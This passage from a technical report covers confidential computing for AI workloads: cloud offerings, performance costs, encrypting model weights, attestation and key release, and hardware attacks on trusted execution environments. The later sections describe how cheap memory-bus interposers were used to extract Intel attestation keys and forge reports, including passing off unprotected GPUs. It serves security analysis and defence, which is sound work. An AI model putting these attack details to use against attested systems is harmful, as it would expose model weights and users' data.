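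AMD calls the TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, IT-Online reported. Google already had a similar system for its own use. The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) describes a service that runs Google's Gemini models on TPUs, relies on an AMD-based trusted execution environment and cuts off administrators' access. That service protects people who use Google's model, whereas the TPU 8tx could let outside customers run their own models.

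### What customers can rent

The table covers the four large clouds, plus CoreWeave, which has published a plan.

| Provider | Generally available with an AI chip | In preview, announced or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | One H100 with SEV-SNP, since September 2024 | Has Rubin racks; confidential use by customers unconfirmed |
| Google Cloud | One H100 with TDX, since July 2025; one RTX PRO 6000 with plain SEV, since August 2026 | TPU 8tx announced; TDX on newer Intel processors, without a GPU, in preview |
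| AWS | None confirmed | Plans Rubin systems; confidential use unconfirmed |
| Oracle | None confirmed | Has Rubin racks; confidential use unconfirmed |
| CoreWeave | None yet | Selected bare-metal machines announced, including one with eight Rubin GPUs |

Google's confidential H100 machine is hard for a business to rely on. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, Google offers it only as "spot" capacity, which Google can take back at short notice, or "flex-start" capacity, for which the customer waits until a machine is free. Google sells it in three zones (a zone is roughly a data centre or group of them) and doesn't accept reservations.

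The machine with the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, is much easier to get because Google offers it in 36 zones and accepts reservations. But Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists it under plain SEV, which lacks the page-ownership checks of SEV-SNP and is therefore weaker against a hypervisor that actively interferes with memory. The H100 machine, whose TDX processor makes such checks, is the better choice for Google customers worried about that.

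The AWS products that are easy to confirm protect only the main processor. enclaive's *Supported Cloud Configurations* lists SEV-SNP on two families of AWS machines, neither of which has GPUs. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* recommends AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which split off part of a virtual machine's processors and memory into an isolated compartment. An enclave has no GPU, and AWS's hypervisor isolates it, so the customer still has to trust AWS. Oracle's established confidential machines use plain SEV and also lack GPUs. A customer of either company should get written confirmation before assuming that confidential mode is available on a rented GPU.

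Very large customers can negotiate services that aren't on the public price list. Lugani and Narjala say that Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles requests too demanding for Apple devices, to Google's data centres. The arrangement combines TDX with Blackwell GPUs, and Google and Apple jointly developed the open-source software that runs the host machines. A frontier developer could presumably negotiate something similar.

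### Training across thousands of GPUs

No product on general sale can protect an entire frontier training run. Google says its confidential GPU machines can't form clusters for jobs that span several servers. A run on 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 protected groups of eight GPUs, or 139 if each group were a whole Rubin rack. All the groups would have to exchange data throughout the run.

The hard part is protecting the data that GPUs exchange over a network during training. Developers often train several copies of a model in parallel on different data and combine the adjustments to their weights after each step. At two bytes per weight, each copy of a model with 400 billion weights produces about 800 gigabytes of adjustments per step. GPUs normally send this data directly to the network card. A card outside the protected area must receive only encrypted data, so the data must first go back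 through the confidential virtual machine, which is slow.

Intel and AMD have designed extensions that let approved devices access protected memory directly, but Schambach and colleagues found that NVIDIA did not yet support them for its confidential GPUs. A developer could still connect many confidential machines using its own encryption, but it would have to build and maintain that system and accept slower training.

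Encryption in use is more practical for smaller training jobs. A developer can fine-tune a modest model inside one protected machine, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8tx as suitable for small-scale training as well as confidential inference. For the largest models, developers have to rely on staff controls, isolation and egress limits during training. They can add encryption in use once the model is finished, but a thief who gets into the training cluster before then can take the weights.

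### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA advertises confidential inference at "up to 98%" of normal performance. It ran Qwen 3.5 on an HGX B300 server with TDX, with confidential mode on and off, and kept everything else the same. It varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256 and used prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens, with answers of 1,024 tokens.

NVIDIA's own results are a little worse than the slogan. Throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and by 3.9% on average. Only two of the 14 settings kept 98% or more of their throughput. NVIDIA also recorded how long users waited for the first token but left that out of its results table. The figures are still good, but they come from the company that sells the chips, and were measured on software it had helped tune for this mode.

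Schambach and colleagues, who work at a German university and two companies, got much worse results. They ran a far smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on a single H200, with prompts and answers of 128 tokens. They reported a throughput overhead of 35.0% to 62.8%, which was generally lower with larger batches of requests. The delay between tokens rose by 35.2% to 73.9%.

The throughput percentages probably measure how much faster the unprotected machine was. A machine that takes 35.2% longer per token produces about 26% fewer tokens in the same time, so the actual loss of throughput was probably between about 26% and 40%. That is still several times NVIDIA's worst result.

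Most of the difference probably comes from how much work the GPU does each time the main processor contacts it. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. In confidential mode, encryption adds time to each kernel launch, and the added time hardly depends on how long the kernel runs. If it adds 5 microseconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, a kernel that normally takes 10 microseconds takes 15, and the GPU gets a third less done. With a kernel that normally takes 1,000 microseconds, the GPU gets only 0.5% less done. Kernels are shorter with small models, short prompts and small batches.

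Data transfers cause the other large loss, because all data moving between the main processor and the GPU has to be encrypted and copied an extra time. Even a text prompt of 8,192 tokens takes up only about 33 kilobytes, at four bytes per token. Loading the weights takes longer but happens once, when the service starts. Jobs slow down most when they keep moving large amounts of data, for example because the model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory and parts of it have to stay in the server's main memory until needed.

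Software can recover some of the speed. NVIDIA describes one change that bundles many kernels into a single launch and another that lets the GPU keep working while finished tokens are sent back. A customer with older software should expect a larger loss. Batch size also doesn't fully explain the loss. In NVIDIA's tests with short prompts, it grew from 2.0% at 4 simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128.

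To calculate how many GPUs it needs to keep total throughput constant, a customer divides its current number of GPUs by the share of performance that remains. The table starts from 1,000 unprotected GPUs and rounds up.

| Loss of throughput | GPUs needed | Extra GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, NVIDIA's advertised figure | 1,021 | 21 |
| 7.5%, NVIDIA's worst result | 1,082 | 82 |
| 15%, an illustrative middle case | 1,177 | 177 |
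| 26%, the likely best case in the H200 test | 1,352 | 352 |

A company serving a valuable model would probably accept a 2% performance loss readily in exchange for the protection. Many would hesitate at 15%, because they would have to buy about 18% more GPUs, plus the power to run them, to make up for the loss. The published results differ so much that customers should measure the loss on their own workload before deciding. Neither test measured training.

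### Protecting weights during inference

A developer can use confidential inference to run its model on machines whose operator it doesn't fully trust. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, set out the procedure:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, which produces an attestation.
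3. A key service that the developer controls checks the attestation and releases the key only if the hardware and software are as expected.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

With a confidential GPU, the weights then reach the GPU through the same encrypted transfer as a prompt. The provider stores the model and can copy the file, but never handles a readable version. According to Bartock and colleagues, this requires the provider to keep the platform patched and somebody to verify its configuration. Their example is modest, an encrypted model that makes predictions from sample health data.

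This arrangement could let a developer send a model to places it otherwise never would. A bank might want to run a frontier model in its own building so that customer records never leave, but the developer would refuse to hand over the weights. A confidential machine can protect both the weights and the records, as long as the bank checks that the software inside cannot send data out.

Google plans something like this. TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to install the TPU 8tx in their own data centres, and that a Google executive said the technology lowers the risk from people with physical access. This is the most worrying case for a frontier developer, because the party it distrusts controls the building that houses the machine.

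In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, the security firm CENSUS tested Google's H100 machines and found that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended. This matters because most descriptions of these products come from the companies selling them. CENSUS also found two problems that affect model weights. Customers could check a hash of the firmware that starts the virtual machine, but they couldn't find out what the firmware did because its source code wasn't available. There was also no way to revoke keys stored inside the virtual machine, so a developer that learned of a break-in would have to rely on the provider to shut the machine down.

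### What encryption in use leaves exposed

The hardware protects whatever software the customer loads, even if that software is flawed or malicious. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the inference server can therefore read the weights from inside the protected area. The malicious model files that Wiz uploaded to Hugging Face and Replicate would also have run in a confidential virtual machine, although the virtual machine might have contained the damage.

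Legitimate administrators can also get inside a confidential virtual machine. Many AI services use Kubernetes to manage their containers, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside the machine with full privileges. If the provider runs Kubernetes for the customer, that administrator may be the insider the customer wanted to exclude. To prevent this, they check the AI application separately, give decryption keys only to it and switch off the functions that copy the machine's memory. They measured no slowdown beyond that of confidential mode itself, though one of the companies involved, Scontain, develops the software they used.

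Encryption also does not prevent leaks through a model's outputs. A model fine-tuned on patient records may reveal one to the wrong person, even over an encrypted connection. A customer with ordinary access can also collect a model's answers and train a cheaper imitation on them without obtaining the weights.

Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a service will stay up. Schambach and colleagues left attacks that take a service down out of their analysis, because anyone who controls the infrastructure can carry them out trivially. Confidential mode can also make outages more likely. Google can move some virtual machines to another server during maintenance without stopping them, but not confidential ones with GPUs. Its TDX and SEV-SNP machines also don't support the usual Linux tool for saving a copy of memory after a crash, so engineers have less information when they look for the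 cause. A hospital that depends on such a service would need a second one ready, preferably with another provider.

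## Checking attestation before releasing a secret

A confidential machine protects a model only if the developer can tell it apart from an ordinary machine before sending the decryption key. The developer requests attestation reports from the processor and the GPU, and releases the key only if both pass. Checking the signatures is fairly easy, but knowing which measurements to expect is much harder, and customers of the large clouds often have to ask the provider for them.

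### From a random number to a key

Suppose a developer has uploaded an encrypted model and wants to run it on a confidential virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The steps below roughly follow the system CENSUS built on Google's machines, with a key broker added as the developer's key service.

1. The developer's software sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
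2. The virtual machine creates a certificate for its encrypted connection and asks the processor for a report. The report contains measurements of Intel's TDX module, the machine's firmware and software loaded at start-up. It also has a 64-byte field for the virtual machine to fill in, which here holds the nonce and a hash of the new certificate.
3. An Intel program outside the virtual machine signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.
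4. The virtual machine sends a nonce to the GPU and gets a second report. The GPU signs it with a key created at start-up, and an identity key built into the chip certifies that key.
5. The attestation verifier checks both reports.
6. If they pass, the key broker sends the model's key over the encrypted connection, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

The verifier's work in step 5 consists of several checks, and each one rules out a different problem.

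| Check | Problem it rules out |
|---|---|
| The nonce matches | Somebody is sending an old report again |
| The certificates lead back to Intel or NVIDIA | The chip is a fake |
| The maker has not revoked a certificate | The maker no longer vouches for the chip or its keys |
| The firmware is recent enough | The chip is genuine but has a known flaw |
| Debug and development modes are off | The operator can look inside |
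| The measurements match the reference values | The machine loaded unexpected software |

NVIDIA supplies most of what the verifier needs to check the GPU. In the process Schambach and colleagues describe, the verifier uses one NVIDIA service to check for revoked certificates and reads the driver and firmware versions from the GPU's attestation report. It then downloads NVIDIA's expected measurements for those versions from another service and compares them with the measurements in the report.

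A developer can also avoid using a broker by creating a disk-encryption key inside the virtual machine and locking it to the machine's measurements. The machine can then restart on its own, but nobody can revoke the key. A broker allows revocation, but if it fails, the service may be unable to restart. The broker is also an attractive target for attackers. Schambach and colleagues run theirs inside a trusted execution environment, so the customer can check the broker's attestation before trusting it with a key.

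### When a patched driver changes the measurement

Suppose NVIDIA fixes a security flaw in its GPU driver. The developer's engineers install the new driver in the virtual machine's disk image and restart the service. If the start-up process measures the whole image, as it should, the new driver changes the hash. The processor's report no longer matches the reference value, so the broker withholds the key.

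The GPU's report will probably change too, because the driver loads its own firmware onto the GPU. But that report should still pass if the verifier accepts any release for which NVIDIA has published measurements. The mismatch therefore comes from the image, whose reference value the developer has to maintain.

A hash doesn't show what changed, because a one-line security fix and a planted backdoor both produce a new value unrelated to the old one. The developer has three options.

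It can refuse the new image. This is the safest response to an unexplained change, and it also makes sense for an untested driver. When CENSUS installed a newer driver than NVIDIA's guide specified, the virtual machine crashed. But if it refuses the image, the service has to stay down or go back to the driver with the security flaw.

To replace a flawed driver, engineers build and test a new image, calculate its hash, add the hash to the list of accepted reference values, and then install the image across the service. Once every machine has the new driver, they remove the old hash. If they forget this step, somebody could start a machine with the flawed driver and still receive the key.

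A verifier can accept a range of software versions. Firmware usually has a version number, so the verifier can accept any release above a minimum. Hashes have no order, so accepting a range of disk images requires a list of acceptable ones signed by someone trustworthy. Accepting a range saves work and avoids outages, but the developer then accepts software it has never examined. A sensible policy would probably use a minimum version for the chip makers' firmware and exact hashes for the developer's own image.

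*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind several attestation standards, warns that one wrong attestation result could condemn hardware worth millions. In a training run on 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 groups of eight, if each group's check wrongly failed once in 1,000 attempts (an illustrative rate), at least one group would fail in about 71% of start-ups. Operators will be tempted to ignore failures if most of them are false alarms.

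### What a valid report proves

A valid pair of reports shows that genuine Intel and NVIDIA chips started in confidential mode with the expected software. This rules out an ordinary machine passed off as a confidential one and a swapped operating system.

Attestation does not show that the software is safe, because a program with a security hole still passes if its hash matches the reference value. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation alone can't guarantee the absence of vulnerabilities or backdoors, so users still have to trust whoever wrote the code.

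A start-up check also goes out of date. If an intruder broke into the inference server an hour after it received the key, the start-up measurements would stay the same. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeated checks on the platform, the software image and the running system. The work comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and two companies. A program inside or next to the protected area examines the memory and publishes only a signed verdict, because the raw evidence is private and can run to gigabytes. If the verdict is bad, the customer's systems can block access to keys.

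This would shorten the time an intruder goes unnoticed, but it can't take back weights that have already leaked. An intruder who controls the operating system might also interfere with the checking program. Spina and colleagues' framework allows the checking program to run at a higher privilege level than the operating system, which should make interference harder. The framework was still a public draft in May 2026.

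An attestation report covers only one machine, so a developer could show a regulator an attested server doing harmless work while training an undeclared model on thousands of others. Attestation might eventually help prove that a declared safety evaluation took place, but a regulator would need separate evidence about how many chips the developer has.

### Tying the reports to one machine and one connection

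The customer also needs to know that both reports come from the machine that will receive the key. Otherwise an operator could pass every signature check by combining a valid processor report from one server with a valid GPU report from another, while running the customer's work on an unprotected GPU.

CENSUS linked the processor's and GPU's attestation reports in sequence. The processor's report contained the hash of the virtual machine's certificate, and the client accepted the GPU's result only over a connection that used the same certificate. The client therefore knew that the attested virtual machine had delivered the result. Intel offered a combined check of processor and GPU, but it did not work on Google's cloud at the time.

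MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) describes another way to link the processor's and GPU's reports, which is to include the same nonce in both. This shows that both chips answered the same request, but not that they work together. To show that, the driver inside the virtual machine has to check the GPU it is using, and the processor's report has to cover the driver. CENSUS found that the GPU's report confirms the firmware on the GPU but not the integrity of the driver that loaded it. A malicious driver could interfere with the encryption between the two chips, and a customer who checks only the GPU's report has not verified the driver.

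A customer also needs to check that it is connected to the machine that was verified. Many verification services turn a report into a token, a short signed statement that the machine passed. Gonzalez and Kolga (2025), in *Don't Trust, Verify*, warn that a malicious operator could copy a token and use it from another machine. Their solution for Google Cloud gives the virtual machine a private signing key and puts the matching public key's fingerprint in the token. The virtual machine signs a value unique to each new connection, so a stolen token is useless without the private key. The machine also doesn't need a new token for every customer, which matters because Google limits each project to five attestations a second by default.

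There isn't yet a standard way to do this, so each provider or customer has to design its own method and may get it wrong. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) sets out goals for building attestation into TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. It is a draft for the IETF, which sets internet standards.

### How much customers could check in 2025

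In *SoK*, a systematic review, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) examined whether customers of Azure, AWS and Google Cloud could avoid trusting the provider. They asked how customers identify their machines, which measurements customers can reproduce, and which software and companies customers must still trust. They assumed that the chips work correctly and that everything the provider controls might be hostile.

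The study covered four kinds of confidential virtual machine and one container service, all without GPUs. It left out AWS's Nitro Enclaves and Google's machines with plain SEV, which depend more heavily on the provider. None of the five met the study's standard.

| Service | What a customer could check | What the customer had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, SEV-SNP | That the chip is genuine; the operating system, if it trusts Microsoft's software | Closed firmware and a closed Microsoft layer inside the virtual machine |
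| Azure, containers | A report straight from the chip, with a hash of the rules on which containers may run | The closed Microsoft software that enforces the rules |
| AWS, SEV-SNP | A report straight from the chip; firmware that anyone can rebuild from public code | The operating system |
| Google, SEV-SNP | A report straight from the chip | Closed firmware and the operating system |
| Google, TDX | A report straight from the chip; measurements that identify the machine | The closed firmware that records those measurements |

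On Azure's virtual machines, customers couldn't ask the chip for a report directly. Microsoft's layer requested one at start-up and stored it, so customers couldn't put a fresh nonce in it. The same layer ran the virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records and signs measurements. Customers could use Microsoft's verification service or their own verifier. Microsoft's service ran in a protected area and had its own attestation, but its code was closed, so customers could only compare the code's hash with a value from Microsoft.

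AWS had the most open firmware, but the chip measured only the firmware. A closed AWS tool modified the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer couldn't download the modified image to calculate its hash. AWS offered a virtual TPM that could measure the operating system, but it ran outside the protected machine, under the hypervisor that the customer was trying not to trust. Eisoldt and colleagues assumed that Google's virtual TPM also ran outside the protected machine, because they found no documentation of it.

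Only Google's TDX machines had measurements detailed enough to identify a particular machine at start-up. On the others, a customer might not notice that it was connected to a tampered copy. Even with TDX, Google's closed firmware recorded the measurements of the operating system, so a malicious version of the firmware could record false ones.

These services are still useful to many customers, although Eisoldt and colleagues call them strictly speaking superfluous because they don't exclude the provider. A machine with closed firmware can keep out an individual administrator, as AWS's Nitro design can, even though it offers little protection against the provider itself. Eisoldt and colleagues suggest that providers keep control partly because of legal pressure and partly because letting customers supply firmware is difficult in practice. They also note that many customers use these services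 to protect data from business partners and are content to trust the provider.

Some of these findings may be out of date. For example, Microsoft was already developing an open-source version of its layer, although its customers' machines did not yet use it. Customers should check the current product before relying on the table.

CENSUS tested a different combination, TDX with an H100 GPU, on early-access Google machines in 2025. It could predict some of the start-up measurements exactly. It also rebuilt the Intel program that signs reports and got the same hash as Intel. But it couldn't reproduce the TDX module, because Intel provided no tools for doing so.

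CENSUS also found that Intel can recreate the private keys behind its chips' certificates, so Intel could in principle sign a false report that passes every check. CENSUS considered this unlikely, but customers have no test that would rule it out. Intel's verification service also had a bug, so CENSUS advised customers to compare the token with the original report. The study covered only one cloud, and its results may not apply to others.

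### Better reference values and more independent verifiers

Reproducible builds address the problem of closed firmware. The provider publishes the source code and exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them should get the hash in the attestation report. This connects the running program to code that people can read, but someone still has to read it, and small differences in the build tools can change the hash. CENSUS found that one of its build scripts could reuse an old environment and produce inconsistent results.

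Companies are also reluctant to publish valuable code. Gonzalez and Kolga's answer is to run the secret program inside an open-source sandbox that anyone can rebuild. The sandbox stops the program from saving data, keeping logs or opening network connections. The user only needs to examine the sandbox to know that the program can't leak data in these ways. This protects the user's privacy, but it doesn't show that the program gives correct answers.

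A transparency log is a public list of software releases that the operator can only add to. Each new state of the log depends on the earlier entries, so anyone who kept a copy of an earlier state could detect a change to an old entry. If customers' software refuses to connect to a machine whose measurements are missing from the log, the operator can't secretly give one customer a special version. A log makes a malicious release harder to hide, but Trusted Computing Group notes that it doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software.

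These measures are expensive, and the 2024 transparency framework notes that the returns are unclear, which may discourage companies from adopting them. A shared audit spreads the cost, because all of a vendor's customers can rely on it.

A customer can also run its own verifier. CENSUS did this for the processor by downloading Intel's certificates and revocation lists and using them to check the report. The decision then doesn't depend on the provider's verification service or any mistakes in it. This does not help much if the customer still has to get the expected firmware hash from the provider. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) notes, however, that some controls at the High level of FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, need evidence independent of the provider.

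GPUs are harder to check independently. MITRE listed no way to do so on managed clouds without a service run by the chip maker, though it said vendors planned to offer an alternative. A verifier can compare the measurements on the customer's own machine, as in Schambach and colleagues' procedure, but it still gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

Another option is to pay a third party to check the attestation. DigiCert, which issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, has announced an attestation service with Google Cloud. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* reports that DigiCert will check cloud systems and workloads and sign the results. A second signature could stop Google from changing a verdict on its own. But the announcement does not specify which measurements DigiCert checks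 or how it gets the reference values. If Google supplies both the closed firmware and the expected hash, DigiCert can confirm that they match without knowing what the firmware does.

Independence also depends on who makes the chips. If the chip maker and the cloud provider are separate companies, they would usually have to cooperate to deceive a customer. Trusted Computing Group observes that this separation has become less clear as providers make more of their own chips.

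### What outsiders can inspect at Apple and Google

Before an Apple device sends anything to Private Cloud Compute, it checks that the server's attested software appears in a public transparency log. Apple can make every device perform this check because it controls the software on both the device and the server. Few other companies could do that. The user still has to trust Apple's software on the device to perform the check properly.

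Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outside researchers check the log's consistency, download the programs in each release and run a release on a Mac. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the ones that check servers' attestation and filter their logs, as SecurityWeek reported. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, the Mac version's start-up process and kernel differ from those on the servers, so a researcher could miss a problem in those parts of the real system.

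Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how one of the security firm's researchers used this access and Apple's tools to find a serious flaw in the software that sets up the servers. Apple paid a $150,000 reward. Because the flaw was in software that Apple had published, the affected release could have passed attestation, and it took a person examining the software to find the flaw.

Apple also commissions quarterly audit reports on how it sets up, checks and protects these servers. It notes that the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services themselves.

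The extension to Google's data centres is a harder test because Apple doesn't own the machines there. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log for the software and a separate append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or compromised vendor should not be able to fake it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that outsiders can inspect the host machines' software, which an ordinary customer usually can't.

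Apple announced this design in June 2026 and planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. It also promised an updated security guide and research programme later in the year. The design addresses several of the weaknesses that Eisoldt and colleagues found, but it required cooperation between Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA.

Users of Google's Private AI Compute mostly have to trust Google, which designs the TPUs, owns the data centres and supplies the models. The Hacker News reported that NCC Group, which also reviewed AWS's Nitro design, examined the service in 2025 and found three problems in how Google had implemented attestation, which Google was working to fix. Such a review can find flaws that users could not, but users still have to trust the reviewer and hope later versions are as good as the one it examined.

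## What physical access to the server can undo

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. In 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open a server can steal such a key with less than $1,000 of equipment. This may be a small risk for a bank that uses a large provider's guarded data centre, but it is a much larger one for an inspector who distrusts the operator, because the operator owns the building and can open any server in it.

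*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it, which works only while the provider does not tamper with the hardware.

### Why encrypted memory can still leak

Server processors usually encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which is fast and takes up no extra memory. But under one key, it always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same block. Someone who records the traffic between the processor and its memory chips can't decrypt a block, but can see when one repeats. If a program keeps loading one of a few known values, the observer can work out which block stands for which value. Programs that sign messages often handle their secret key a few bits at a time, so these repeats can reveal the whole key.

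AES-XTS also lacks integrity protection, which would let the processor detect an altered block, and freshness protection, which would let it detect an old block that somebody has put back. The page-ownership records in SEV-SNP and TDX stop a hypervisor from exploiting these gaps, but a device on the connection between the processor and its memory can redirect a request after the processor has approved the address.

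Intel once offered stronger protection in SGX, an older technology that isolates a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel dropped the integrity and replay checks when it moved SGX from PCs to servers, and that weaker encryption let it raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Large AI models need far more than 512 megabytes.

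### Four attacks on protected memory

A team that includes researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed the first two attacks in the table, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two. The costs are the researchers' own figures for equipment. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Platform | Access needed | Cost | What the researchers obtained | Chip makers' reply |
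|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD's protected virtual machines | Memory module | $10 | Access to protected memory | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Device between processor and memory | Under €50 | Ability to corrupt or replay protected memory; on Intel, to read and write it | Intel: out of scope, though newer chips have a partial defence |
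| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Device between processor and memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Device between processor and memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; a program's signing key on AMD | Both: out of scope |

Battering RAM can bypass the defences that both chip makers added against BadRAM, according to SecurityWeek. Firmware on Intel servers checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory, but Battering RAM's device behaves normally at first and redirects addresses later (The Hacker News, 2025).

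WireTap only reads memory traffic, but it has wider consequences because it targets attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes. Its author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks that relied on SGX. On one network's test version, a forged report was enough to join the network and receive the secret that protects everybody's data.

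TEE.fail extended this to the machines that cloud providers now use for confidential computing. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a server that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a report for any software on any computer, and a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at the highest level of trust. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three to about 15 minutes. The researchers also had to modify the server's operating system, which an operator can easily do. They used second-hand equipment and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of recording memory traffic at around $170,000.

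The researchers also got past NVIDIA's confidential computing checks without breaking into a GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own and ran AI software with no hardware protection. Customers are supposed to prevent such a swap by linking the GPU's report to the processor's, but the link does not protect them if the operator can forge the processor's report.

Chuang and colleagues got a narrower result on AMD's chips, extracting a signing key from a standard encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the feature can't hide memory traffic from a device on the memory connection.

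Chip makers can't fix existing processors with an update. Intel told the researchers that it could not update the memory encryption engine, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### One stolen key and many suspect machines

Each Intel server has its own attestation key, so stealing one copies the identity of only one machine. But customers usually accept a report from any genuine Intel processor with current firmware, so a key stolen from one server can be used to forge reports for others. Security researchers call this "break once, run everywhere". Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, points out that the verifier can't tell whether a report came from a stolen key.

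An operator with 10,000 servers might therefore need to open only one of them. With that server's key, the operator could sign reports for ordinary machines and claim that they run the developer's approved software. The developer's key broker would then release the model's decryption key to those machines, which the operator can read. The other 9,999 processors would still work as designed, but the broker could not distinguish their reports from forgeries until it knew which key was stolen.

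Once Intel revokes the certificate for a stolen key, verifiers that check its revocation list will reject reports signed with that key, while unaffected machines can keep running. But someone has to discover the theft first, and a forged report has a valid signature. A verifier that records identities might notice one processor apparently running in many places at once, although a careful thief could avoid that.

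The server's owner can reset an Intel processor to give it a new identity, but the weakness in its memory encryption remains, so the same attack would work again. A thief could also copy a key before a customer buys the processor and use the key years later. Elod raised this worry about second-hand chips in a post on Intel's user forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, and asked whether an audit and a physical seal would solve it. Nobody had replied by November 2025.

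### When the chip makers' exclusion is reasonable

Both chip makers exclude these attacks from the protections they promise. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after the third attack. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix.

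Both chip makers had stated this exclusion before the attacks. Intel cites a paper from 2021, and AMD cites its original technical paper on SEV-SNP. But Intel's marketing has been less clear. An Intel white paper on TDX claims some defence against "limited forms" of physical attack, including active attacks on the connection to memory. A customer who read only that white paper could reasonably have expected more protection than TDX provides.

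Confidential computing's exclusion of physical attacks is probably acceptable for a bank that uses a large provider. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. An attacker would have to get equipment in, fit it to a running server and get the data out, probably with help from several people who might talk. Confidential computing protects against the many administrators who can reach a server remotely, and the guards keep out almost everyone else. An employee who works on the hardware still poses some risk, because the attack takes so little time and money.

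Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware for confidential machines before moving to Apple, has argued that removing the host from the circle of trust was a bad aim. In her view, the technology is meant to make it too expensive for a provider to hand over customers' data under compulsion. That is a sensible commercial goal, but it relies on the provider wanting to keep its customers' trust.

Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the threat model for an international agreement should include physical attacks, because the inspected party has access to the chips, and that key theft is comparatively easy for such a party. A state might have the servers for months before the first inspection. It could also pressure a chip maker, which may hold the keys or be able to recreate them. Attestation from an operator's own servers is therefore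 weak evidence for a treaty inspector until somebody else controls access to those servers.

The blockchain networks are the closest commercial equivalent, since some of them let strangers run servers and relied on attestation to keep them honest. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls beyond attestation on who could join or added them. These networks had money at stake and a strong preference for openness, so their use of other controls is good evidence that attestation is not enough when the operator is the adversary.

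If rival operators run the same computation, a single honest one can expose a false result. But each operator that holds the model's weights is another that could leak them. An inspector might accept that risk for a small test program but probably not for a frontier model.

### Protecting memory against changes and replay

Intel's 5th-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 processors already offer one partial countermeasure, an integrity mode (Intel, 2026). The processor calculates a check value of about 28 bits from each memory block's encrypted data, its address and a secret key, and stores the value with the block. If somebody changes the block or moves it to another address, the value no longer matches. A random guess would pass about once in 268 million attempts. The check values take up space that the server would otherwise use to correct memory errors, so the server becomes somewhat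 less reliable.

Intel says this mode helps against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. It doesn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which only read memory traffic. It probably doesn't provide freshness either, because Intel's list of the check value's inputs includes no counter or version number. An old block would presumably still pass if somebody restored it to the same address with its old check value.

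Full protection would need encryption that gives a different result each time, and a way to record which version of each block is current. Both take extra memory and time, which was practical on PC processors because they protected only a few hundred megabytes. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for a whole server needs more research. Customers can't buy this protection for large AI workloads today, and it would require new processors, so it wouldn't protect servers already in use.

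### Enclosures that show tampering

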